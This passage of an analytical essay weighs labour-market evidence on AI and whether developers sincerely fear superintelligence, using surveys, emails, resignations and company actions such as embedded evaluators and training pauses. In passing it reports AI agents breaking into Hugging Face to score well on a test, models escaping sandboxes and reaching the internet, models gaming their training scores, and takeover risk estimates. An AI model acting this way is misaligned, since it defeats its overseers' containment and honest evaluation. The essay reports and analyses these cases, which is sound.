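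|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But the estimate for experienced doctors is imprecise and consistent with a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. Together, the two studies leave deskilling in colonoscopy possible but unproven.

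AI may do more harm to people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a trial from Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could have been due to chance. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code, but the programmers chose how to use it, so the better learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

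The experiment was one short session, and nobody knows whether the gap would last through months of work. It also measured people's failure to acquire a skill rather than the loss of one they already had. Still, it was randomised, unlike the Polish study, and its result came from a company that sells coding assistants.

### Evidence on pay and jobs

There is much less evidence that AI has made labour cheaper across whole occupations. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations with official records, and found that chatbots had essentially no effect on pay or hours up to 2024. Merchant's translators could still have lost income, because an average over 11 occupations can hide a large loss in one small trade. The Danish data also predate agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves.

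The Remote Labor Index is a better test of whether AI could replace people. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as design and data work, at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026) reported a best score of 4.17% in March 2026 and listed it among the reasons to expect slow change. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3%.

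Agents still fail at most of these projects, but their low scores are no longer a reason to dismiss the idea that they could replace workers. The index doesn't measure how many freelancers have lost work. A client who has to check every result to find the good ones may still prefer to pay a person, and many jobs involve meetings, physical tasks or responsibilities that freelance briefs don't include.

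Employment figures take time to reflect new technology. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had declined by 16% in relative terms since late 2022, while employment of older workers had held up. The decline is relative to other groups, so if jobs for other young people had grown by 10%, the actual fall would be about 8%.

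The age pattern fits the idea that AI first replaces beginners, whose work is easier to specify and check. But employers could have cut back on beginners for other reasons, and Tawil notes that other reputable sources dispute the effect. Merchant points out that some companies blame AI for layoffs they wanted to make anyway. If the finding is right, replacement will eventually erode skills too, since people who never get a first job can't become experts.

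### Gains for less skilled workers

Some of the same evidence supports a more optimistic view. In the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced doctors gained most from AI. In a 2023 study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for novices, with little effect on the most experienced. Employers with such tools can hire people who would previously have needed long training, and these workers may earn more than they could elsewhere.

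The researchers thought the assistant worked partly by passing on the habits of the best agents to everyone else. This helps novices, but it closely resembles Taylor's method of collecting skilled workers' knowledge so that employers depend on them less. Taylor defended his method in the same way, saying that people who felt sorry for the machinist overlooked the labourer, who could now do some of the machinist's work for better wages. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the same change helps the labourer and hurts the machinist.

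New kinds of work may also appear. According to Tawil, 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that had emerged since 1940. But new work does not always appear where people lose their old jobs. If one employee supervises four checkout machines that replaced four cashiers, output per worker rises and three jobs disappear. People who expect AI to create plenty of jobs also have to assume that it won't quickly learn to do the new ones. Amodei, whom Tawil quotes, would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses.

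In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders give an example of how AI's effect on work can depend on who decides how to use it. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues.

People who worry about AI at work disagree about a pause. Some think the debate about superintelligence distracts from how employers already use AI. A pause might also suit employers, because it would not restrict existing tools. Others think deskilling and job loss are reasons to stop AI development altogether.

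### Superintelligence as a distraction

Resnikoff wants unions to negotiate over particular machines now instead of debating "a vague, all too speculative future". Resnikoff argues that American employers in the 1950s presented automation as inevitable progress, and union leaders were afraid of seeming to oppose it. At a 1957 meeting, one union official worried that the labour movement would get a reputation as "weepers". The meatpackers' union let companies bring in power tools in return for better retirement benefits and the right to transfer jobs, and advised members who lost their jobs to retrain. Its president later said this had trained people "so that they could be unemployed at a higher level of skill".

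Merchant also warns of a wide gap between what technology executives predict and what happens at work, in an interview republished by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. In its reply to the 2023 letter, DAIR accused the letter's supporters of distracting from what companies were already doing.

This is good advice for a union negotiating a contract. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won protections for their credits and pay, without settling whether superintelligence was possible. The advice is weaker as an argument against a pause, because a government can regulate AI at work and limit the training of new models at the same time.

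Resnikoff's advice also depends on AI being mostly "a story about technology" and on employers breaking jobs up rather than replacing the people who do them. That forecast was reasonable for the chatbots the essay discusses, which could not do a screenwriter's job. But the agents of late 2026 can complete many freelance projects from start to finish, and a union that had prepared only for jobs to get worse would be badly placed if its members were replaced.

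### Whether a pause would suit employers

The 2023 letter and PauseAI's treaty would both let employers keep using the AI they already have, but none of these labour critics argues outright that a pause therefore serves employers' interests. Schneier and Sanders come closest, objecting that a pause is framed as a response to the technology and ignores the economic system around it. They would rather tax profits, enforce antitrust law and steer AI towards public benefit than slow it down.

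No one seems to have documented an intention to deskill workers behind the calls for a pause, whereas Taylor's critics could quote his aim from his own book. Companies have said openly that they want AI to do people's work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is evidence of why companies build AI, but it doesn't show why some of their leaders want to build it more slowly.

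A pause could still help employers without anyone intending it. AI companies that could not train stronger models would probably put more effort into selling the ones they had, so office workers might see more AI at work during a pause, at least for a while.

But employers have those tools with or without a pause, and they would get better ones if development continued. A pause in October 2025 would have left them with agents that could complete 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, instead of the 41.3% that agents could complete thirteen months later. An employer whose only aim was cheap labour would want faster progress. A pause would suit such an employer only if legislators passed it in place of rules on how companies may use AI at work. People who want both measures can reduce that risk by putting them in the same bill.

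### Stopping AI to protect workers

Garrison Lovely's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* (2026) responds to the July statement in which AI company employees asked for tools to slow development. Lovely, a journalist who wrote the book *Obsolete*, had long recommended building a "pause button" and still welcomes one, but now finds it "wholly inadequate". Lovely sees the AI industry as a project to make people obsolete, and thinks it makes little sense to prepare to pause the project when people object to the project itself.

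If loss of control is the only worry, a pause can end once researchers know how to align advanced AI. That would not be enough for Lovely, because an AI that reliably did what its owners wanted could replace workers even more easily. Lovely also asks what it would mean to align such machines in a world of despots. A halt on these grounds would have to last until people had another source of income and political power, which makes it much closer to a ban than to a pause.

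Sterri and Skjelbred also argue for a ban, but their goal is to prevent human extinction, and they think labour movements are the force most likely to achieve it. Few people will organise against a danger they haven't seen, but many will if they lose their jobs. Unions have members in many countries and experience of pressuring governments. Small businesses and even employers' organisations might join them if AI threatened their survival.

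The plan depends on rapid job losses. If AI displaces workers gradually, governments can calm them with small concessions, and they may blame themselves for not keeping up. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI or a basic income. Once enough people were angry, campaigners would turn that anger into a demand to stop frontier research.

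Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is "ethically dubious". Mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, make international agreements harder, and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. They defend it on the grounds that society normally allows companies to replace workers with machines, largely because almost everyone benefits in the long run. But that defence fits badly with a plan to stop the technology before most of those benefits arrive, because workers would bear the usual harms of automation and receive less of the usual benefit.

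The plan could also defeat itself, because workers would have little reason to trust campaigners who had helped to speed up their layoffs. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore imagine one group pushing automation while another builds the coalition. They leave open whether the two groups could coordinate without the public finding out. A labour-led campaign does not need to speed up automation, since unions can organise around job losses that happen anyway.

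Every version of the argument has a timing problem, because AI might become dangerous before it has put many people out of work. A company can use a new model in its own laboratories long before hospitals and banks adopt it. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will stop paying unless AI products make money, so widespread automation should come before dangerous AI. But Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion by June 2026 without mass unemployment, which suggests that companies can pay for much stronger models before a labour backlash begins.

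Workers may not ask for a ban, either. Jacobin's *What a Marxist Classic Can Teach Us About Embracing AI* (2023) draws on Braverman's hope that workers who control their own work could use machines to escape drudgery. Merchant likewise wants workers to have a real say in how their employers use AI, and recalls that some people in the Luddites' time proposed taxing machine-made cloth to support those who lost work. For a translator who already spends the day correcting AI drafts, a say in how AI is used would matter more than a ban on stronger models, which would leave the current ones in use.

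## The evidence that developers fear superintelligence

The commercial explanation of the AI companies' warnings is most convincing if the people giving the warnings don't believe them. A warning is better evidence that the speaker believes it if they had little to gain from it, gave it in private, or lost something by giving it.

### What the founders wrote early on

In early 2015, before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. In the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but much less likely to kill everyone.

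Altman argued that most goals are easier to reach with resources that people are using, so a machine could wipe people out without hating them, just as people wash their hands without hating bacteria. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted. An example came eleven years later, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in an attempt to do well on a test.

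Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview, when the company was a tiny start-up.

These statements can't have been attempts to advertise a product by making it sound dangerous, because neither man had one to sell. But Altman already cared about which developers would be ahead. In a follow-up post, he asked governments to regulate superhuman AI, ideally in a way that slowed down the bad developers and sped up the good ones.

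Altman's private emails are better evidence because he did not write them for the public. They became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and *OpenAI email archives* collects them. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

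In the plans that followed, Altman took safety seriously. In June, he proposed that researchers' pay should not depend on what they built, to reduce their conflict of interest. In November, he suggested that staff should need the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

The emails also show some calculation. Altman planned to hold back a public letter about regulation until the new laboratory was under way. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. The sense of mission also helped with recruitment. When DeepMind was preparing counteroffers for OpenAI's first employees, Altman reported that the employees were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

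Some of those employees gave up a lot of money. In February 2016 the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus a small stake in Y Combinator. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. Turning down that much is a costly signal, an act that people are unlikely to take unless they hold the belief they profess. But it is hard to tell which belief it signals, because someone might accept lower pay for a chance to build AI first, whether or not they feared it.

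Much of the fear in the emails concerns who would control AI. Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told Musk that the organisation's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to adopt a structure that would let him become the dictator. Fear that a rival will control AI is a reason to build it faster, unlike the fear that nobody will control it, which is a reason for everyone to slow down.

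Dario Amodei's early work is about loss of control in a much milder sense. In June 2016, while at Google, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discusses accidents such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route, or covers its eyes so that it can't see any mess. The paper sets superintelligence aside, arguing that researchers could make progress on accidents without discussing extreme scenarios. It shows that Amodei worried about AI going wrong long before he had a company to protect, but it is weak evidence that he already feared superintelligence.

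### Surveys of AI researchers

Founders are a tiny and unusual group. Surveys show whether researchers with no AI company to promote share their fear.

The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), contacted about 20,000 people in autumn 2023 who had recently published at six leading AI venues. 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. The survey asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

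| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, with no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. The medians are also inconsistent, because the median for extinction through loss of control is twice the median for extinction from AI in general, which includes loss of control and so must be at least as likely. Different people answered each version, but the wording probably affected their answers too. The survey is therefore good evidence that many researchers took the danger seriously in 2023, but it doesn't reliably measure how large the danger is.

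Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". If other sceptics also refused, the survey would exaggerate researchers' fears.

*FAQ*, Grace's 2025 defence of the survey's methods, gives reasons to think this effect was small. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the team paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, a figure that campaigners keen to take part cannot have produced.

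Respondents were divided on whether AI should slow down. About 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, 38% preferred faster progress, and 27% preferred the current speed. But 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more.

A survey from University College London seems to show much less fear. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and categorized 3,718 written answers. Existential risk came up in 3.4% and alignment or control in 4%, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. They concluded that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology.

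The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The London question records what comes to mind first, so it doesn't measure how many people think extinction is a real possibility.

The London survey also has a lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4%. They published the results in March 2026 but collected the responses in June and July 2024, long before the events that alarmed Amodei. And 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey is weak evidence about frontier developers. Respondents who worked in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI, the opposite of what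 one would expect if the industry's staff were exaggerating the danger.

More recent results suggest that experts' concern depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI remained merely a capable assistant until 2030, and at 10% if AI could match or surpass the best humans by 2030. The experts answered before the July attack.

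The newest survey suggests that support for a slowdown is growing. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress, but that question was about AI progress in general and did not mention stopping, so the change in wording may explain some of the difference.

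### Who signed the July statement

None of these surveys shows what people inside the leading companies think. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 request for tools to slow development, is the largest public sign of their views. On the evening it appeared, Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared the number of signatures from each company with its headcount on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives the figures.

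| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares can't tell us how many employees are afraid, because the headcounts are rough and include people in sales, law and other jobs far from research, and people who didn't sign may have been busy, cautious or unaware of the statement. But the list includes a large share of the best-known scientists. *Pacing the Frontier* names Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah of Anthropic, Mark Chen of OpenAI, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Zaremba also signed. Musk's company SpaceXAI was conspicuously absent, according to thezvi, even though Musk had been warning about AI for longer than almost anyone else in the industry.

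Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most signatories, both endorsed the statement, so their employees were not defying them by signing, and most risked little. Even so, at least a quarter of signatories were anonymous, according to an opinion article in Deseret News. Some may have worried about their careers, but signing anonymously also commits a person to less.

The statement's wording makes it hard to tell what the signatories believe. It mentions "emerging risks" and a loss of understanding or control, but not extinction. Nate Soares complained that the phrase could mean anything from today's security problems to machines replacing humanity. thezvi thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because people who disagree about the danger could all sign.

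Many signatories did not want development to stop. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". One OpenAI employee promised to fight any attempt to pause forever. Dean Ball had criticised the 2025 superintelligence statement for its lack of detail and has since joined OpenAI. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to plan for one.

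Others were much more alarmed. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building these systems without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder. Such comments are better evidence of fear than the statement, because a company looking for good publicity would be unlikely to ask its staff to call its work suicidal.

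### Employees who went further

Some employees have publicly supported measures that their companies oppose. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) names two who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill in September. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly, and said people "shouldn't be playing such games" with it. Google DeepMind's Swante Scholz, who is a software engineer, thought the current path would most probably end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer.

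The commercial explanation does not fit these employees' endorsements, since the bill would pause their companies' main research. But few employees have supported it by name, and those who have may already have been far more worried than their colleagues.

People usually give up more by resigning than by signing a statement. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports the warning that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Coxon had worked in pretraining, which makes models more capable, so Coxon's career did not depend on other people believing that AI is dangerous, as a safety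 researcher's partly does.

Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 was an even costlier signal. Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later changed its policy and let him keep them, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

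Some people who leave an AI company over safety still support building AI. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that it had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic within weeks. His move shows that he distrusted OpenAI's leaders but thought a more careful company should continue the work.

Some people who have stayed also give high estimates of the danger. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who signed the July statement, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In the 2023 survey, between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, also gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster.

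Paul Christiano's warnings have become more urgent. Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and, while at OpenAI, helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no fixed date. By September 2026 he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Forbes Australia reported that in November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring.

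### Why build something you fear?

The obvious objection is that developers who really feared superintelligence would stop building AI. If an engineer said a bridge had a one in ten chance of collapsing but kept selling tickets to cross it, most people would doubt the warning or the engineer's character.

Developers who fear superintelligence usually think disaster is possible, not certain, which partly explains why they still build it. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Someone who expects a 90% chance of cured diseases and great wealth, and a 10% chance of catastrophe, can be frightened and still want to go ahead. Other people may reasonably object to developers taking that gamble on their behalf.

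People also don't always act on what they say they believe. SmarterArticles describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. Most of these people were presumably sincere, but the belief had little effect on their daily lives. An engineer with a mortgage and interesting work could likewise hold the belief sincerely and keep developing AI.

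Developers usually answer differently, saying that someone else would build AI anyway and do it less carefully. Altman had already made the first of these points in an email in May 2015. According to Scher and colleagues, Musk has also indicated that he takes part because he believes superintelligence would happen without him.

This reasoning is strongest for an individual employee. If one of a thousand researchers leaves, the company will hardly slow down, and it may lose someone who would have raised concerns. The reasoning is weaker for founders, because a new company can change how fast the whole industry moves.

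Suppose a company working alone has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A more careful competitor enters, and the race makes both of them hurry. The risk is now 25% if the original company wins and 15% if the newcomer does. If the newcomer has a 30% chance of winning, the total risk is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 25% = 22%, up from 20%. Entering reduces the risk only if the newcomer has a better than even chance of winning. If the newcomer didn't make its competitor hurry, entering would reduce the risk however small that chance was.

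The history of the industry suggests that newcomers sped up AI development. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they feared DeepMind, and several of its senior staff later left to found Anthropic because they wanted a more careful company. Musk started another competitor in 2023 and said that it would be safer too. These founders can't all have been right that their own company was the safest. A commenter on *OpenAI email archives* argues that Musk's funding of OpenAI dramatically intensified a race in which DeepMind had previously had no real competition, though nobody knows how fast DeepMind would have gone alone.

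The answer is also convenient because it lets people do exciting, well-paid work while believing that they are protecting humanity. Almost nothing a competitor does could refute it, since they can treat a careless competitor as proof that the world needs a careful one, and say that a careful competitor might become careless later.

O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern among ordinary researchers. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The researchers who named those worries may not be the same ones who wanted fast development.

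Even if developers are right that others would build AI less carefully, this justifies only a refusal to stop alone. A developer who builds AI purely because of this concern has good reason to support a slowdown that also binds the others.

### Fear, ambition and money together

Records from OpenAI's early years show that one person can have several motives at once, although many critics and defenders of AI companies assume that the companies' leaders are driven by either fear or greed.

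In September 2017, while negotiating with Musk over control of OpenAI, Brockman asked himself in his private notes what would get him to $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). He also thought that accepting Musk's terms would ruin the finances and take away the team's freedom to choose. In the same negotiations, he and Sutskever warned Musk about an AGI dictatorship. Refusing to give Musk control served both Brockman's financial interest and the aim of preventing such a dictatorship, so we can't tell from his refusal which mattered more to him.

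Brockman and Sutskever were unsure about Altman's motives too. They asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals, and told him they didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him. If his closest colleagues couldn't tell what motivated him, outsiders have little chance of working it out from his public statements a decade later.

Ambition may matter at least as much as money. Another reader of the emails suggests that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they can do it better than anyone else. Such people would nearly always find a reason to start their own project instead of improving someone else's, and fear of a careless rival is a very good one. That fear might be real and still lead them to the conclusion they wanted.

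This kind of self-deception is more worrying than lying in one respect. A liar knows where the danger is and may privately act on that knowledge, but someone who sincerely believes that the world is safer with their company in front may never notice when that stops being true.

### Developers who are not afraid

Some of the most important people in AI have never shared this fear. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's worries "hysterical" and said that machines would remain subservient "unless we really mess something up". He thought a huge danger from AI was much less likely than disasters from disease or violence. Ten years later Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement, so a founder's opinion isn't a reliable guide to what the company's scientists think.

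Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, shared a Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but rejects their warnings. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He thinks language models don't really understand the physical world and can't reason or plan well enough to become superintelligent. He also thinks intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. The agents of 2026 have weakened his point about planning. His point about domination resembles Mueller's argument about human desires and has the same weakness.

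Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, seems to have been calm for a stranger reason. According to a New York Times account that a reader quotes under *OpenAI email archives*, Page described a future in which many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, Page accused him of favouring humans over digital life. Musk has said he helped start OpenAI because Page did not take AI safety seriously enough.

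Developers like these have no safety reason to support a pause, and their opposition can be as sincere as Christiano's alarm. They may also profit from continuing, just as Anthropic may profit from its reputation for caution.

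## What companies and their opponents have done, and what motives can show

A company that fears superintelligence may publish the same warning as one that only wants to look responsible. Their actions should differ more than their words, because a company that doesn't believe its own warning has little reason to lose money over it. The leading AI companies have done a lot since September 2026, but most of it has more than one explanation.

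### How much an act reveals

An executive can be frightened, ambitious and greedy at once, so asking which motive is the real one is rarely useful. It is easier to ask what a company would give up. Here, a sincere company is one that would sacrifice a substantial amount of money to make a disaster less likely, rather than only talk about doing so.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far an act should move someone who is unsure:

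P(sincere, given the act) = P(sincere) × P(act if sincere) / [P(sincere) × P(act if sincere) + P(insincere) × P(act if insincere)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of sincere companies would publish a warning about AI, and so would 70% of insincere ones. Someone who starts from even odds that a company is sincere, then sees it publish a warning, should put the chance at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or 56%. Suppose also that 50% of sincere companies would take some expensive step, but only 10% of insincere ones would. Someone who starts from even odds and sees a company take that step should put the chance at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05), or 83%. The step is much better evidence of sincerity than the warning, even though half of the sincere companies wouldn't take it.

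| Chance of sincerity beforehand | After a warning | After no warning | After the costly act | After no costly act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 4% | 36% | 6% |
| 50% | 56% | 25% | 83% | 36% |
| 80% | 84% | 57% | 95% | 69% |

With these numbers, we would learn more from a company's silence than from its warning, because nearly everyone issues warnings. Repeated warnings add little evidence. Treating five warnings from the same company as independent would raise the chance from 50% to 78%, which is far too much if the same people wrote all five for the same reasons.

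A costly signal also stops showing sincerity if the company earns back what it lost. Suppose a delay would cost any company $1 billion in sales. A sincere company that values the extra safety at $1.5 billion will accept the loss, and an insincere one won't. But if grateful customers and investors then bring in $2 billion of new business, both will delay, and outsiders won't be able to tell which one is sincere.

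### Inspectors inside Anthropic

Amodei promised on 12 September to admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access. Six days later Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. For Anthropic, the minimum averages about $200 million a year, or 0.4% of the annualised revenue it had reached by June, so the amount alone is weak evidence of its motives.

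The arrangement with METR, which began in October, requires more of the company. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto a report but can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data or the design of its models, and that METR may then tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

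An insincere company would be reluctant to give up its veto, because the inspectors might embarrass it.

But the inspectors were also commercially useful to Anthropic, which was about to sell shares and needed to reassure investors that safety problems would not spoil the sale. IT之家 reported that, in the week of the METR announcement, Anthropic devoted a large part of its investor presentation to its safety measures. The redactions also kept METR from publishing most of the evidence behind its November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

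That finding is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it seems. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) presents it alongside the chief executive's call for a slowdown, but most of the year that METR measured came before Amodei's first essay, so the figure can't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. Investors may also have welcomed the figure.

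Accenture's independence as an inspector is more doubtful than METR's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the qualities an evaluator needs, which includes owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or settled who should pay them.

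Altman had praised the idea of evaluators, but OpenAI had announced no plan of its own by 19 October. It had, however, let two outside researchers test its internal monitoring for three weeks, and on 22 October METR published the gaps they found.

### OpenAI's share sale and its training pause

On 11 September Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, saying that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Giving up a share sale worth tens of billions of dollars for safety would be a very costly signal.

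The history of OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing makes the decision weak evidence of sincerity. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, points out that people had been talking about 2027 for months and that OpenAI had explained the date in at least three ways. The finance chief had told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. In June the reported reason was price, since Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Markets were also unsettled, and shares in Musk's SpaceX had jumped after its own listing and then tumbled. An insincere company would also have had good reasons to wait. If 60% of sincere companies and 55% of insincere ones would have postponed in those conditions, the postponement raises the probability that OpenAI is sincere only from 50% to 52%.

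OpenAI has also interrupted training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, dates a training delay to September, after an internal model got round security measures and reached the internet. Whether there was one pause or two, OpenAI probably gave up more by pausing than it would have by publishing an essay. But a company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation would also stop to fix a security failure, so a pause after an accident is weaker evidence of a company's motives than an unforced one.

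### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, sets out what he wants Congress to require of companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises the five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
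2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
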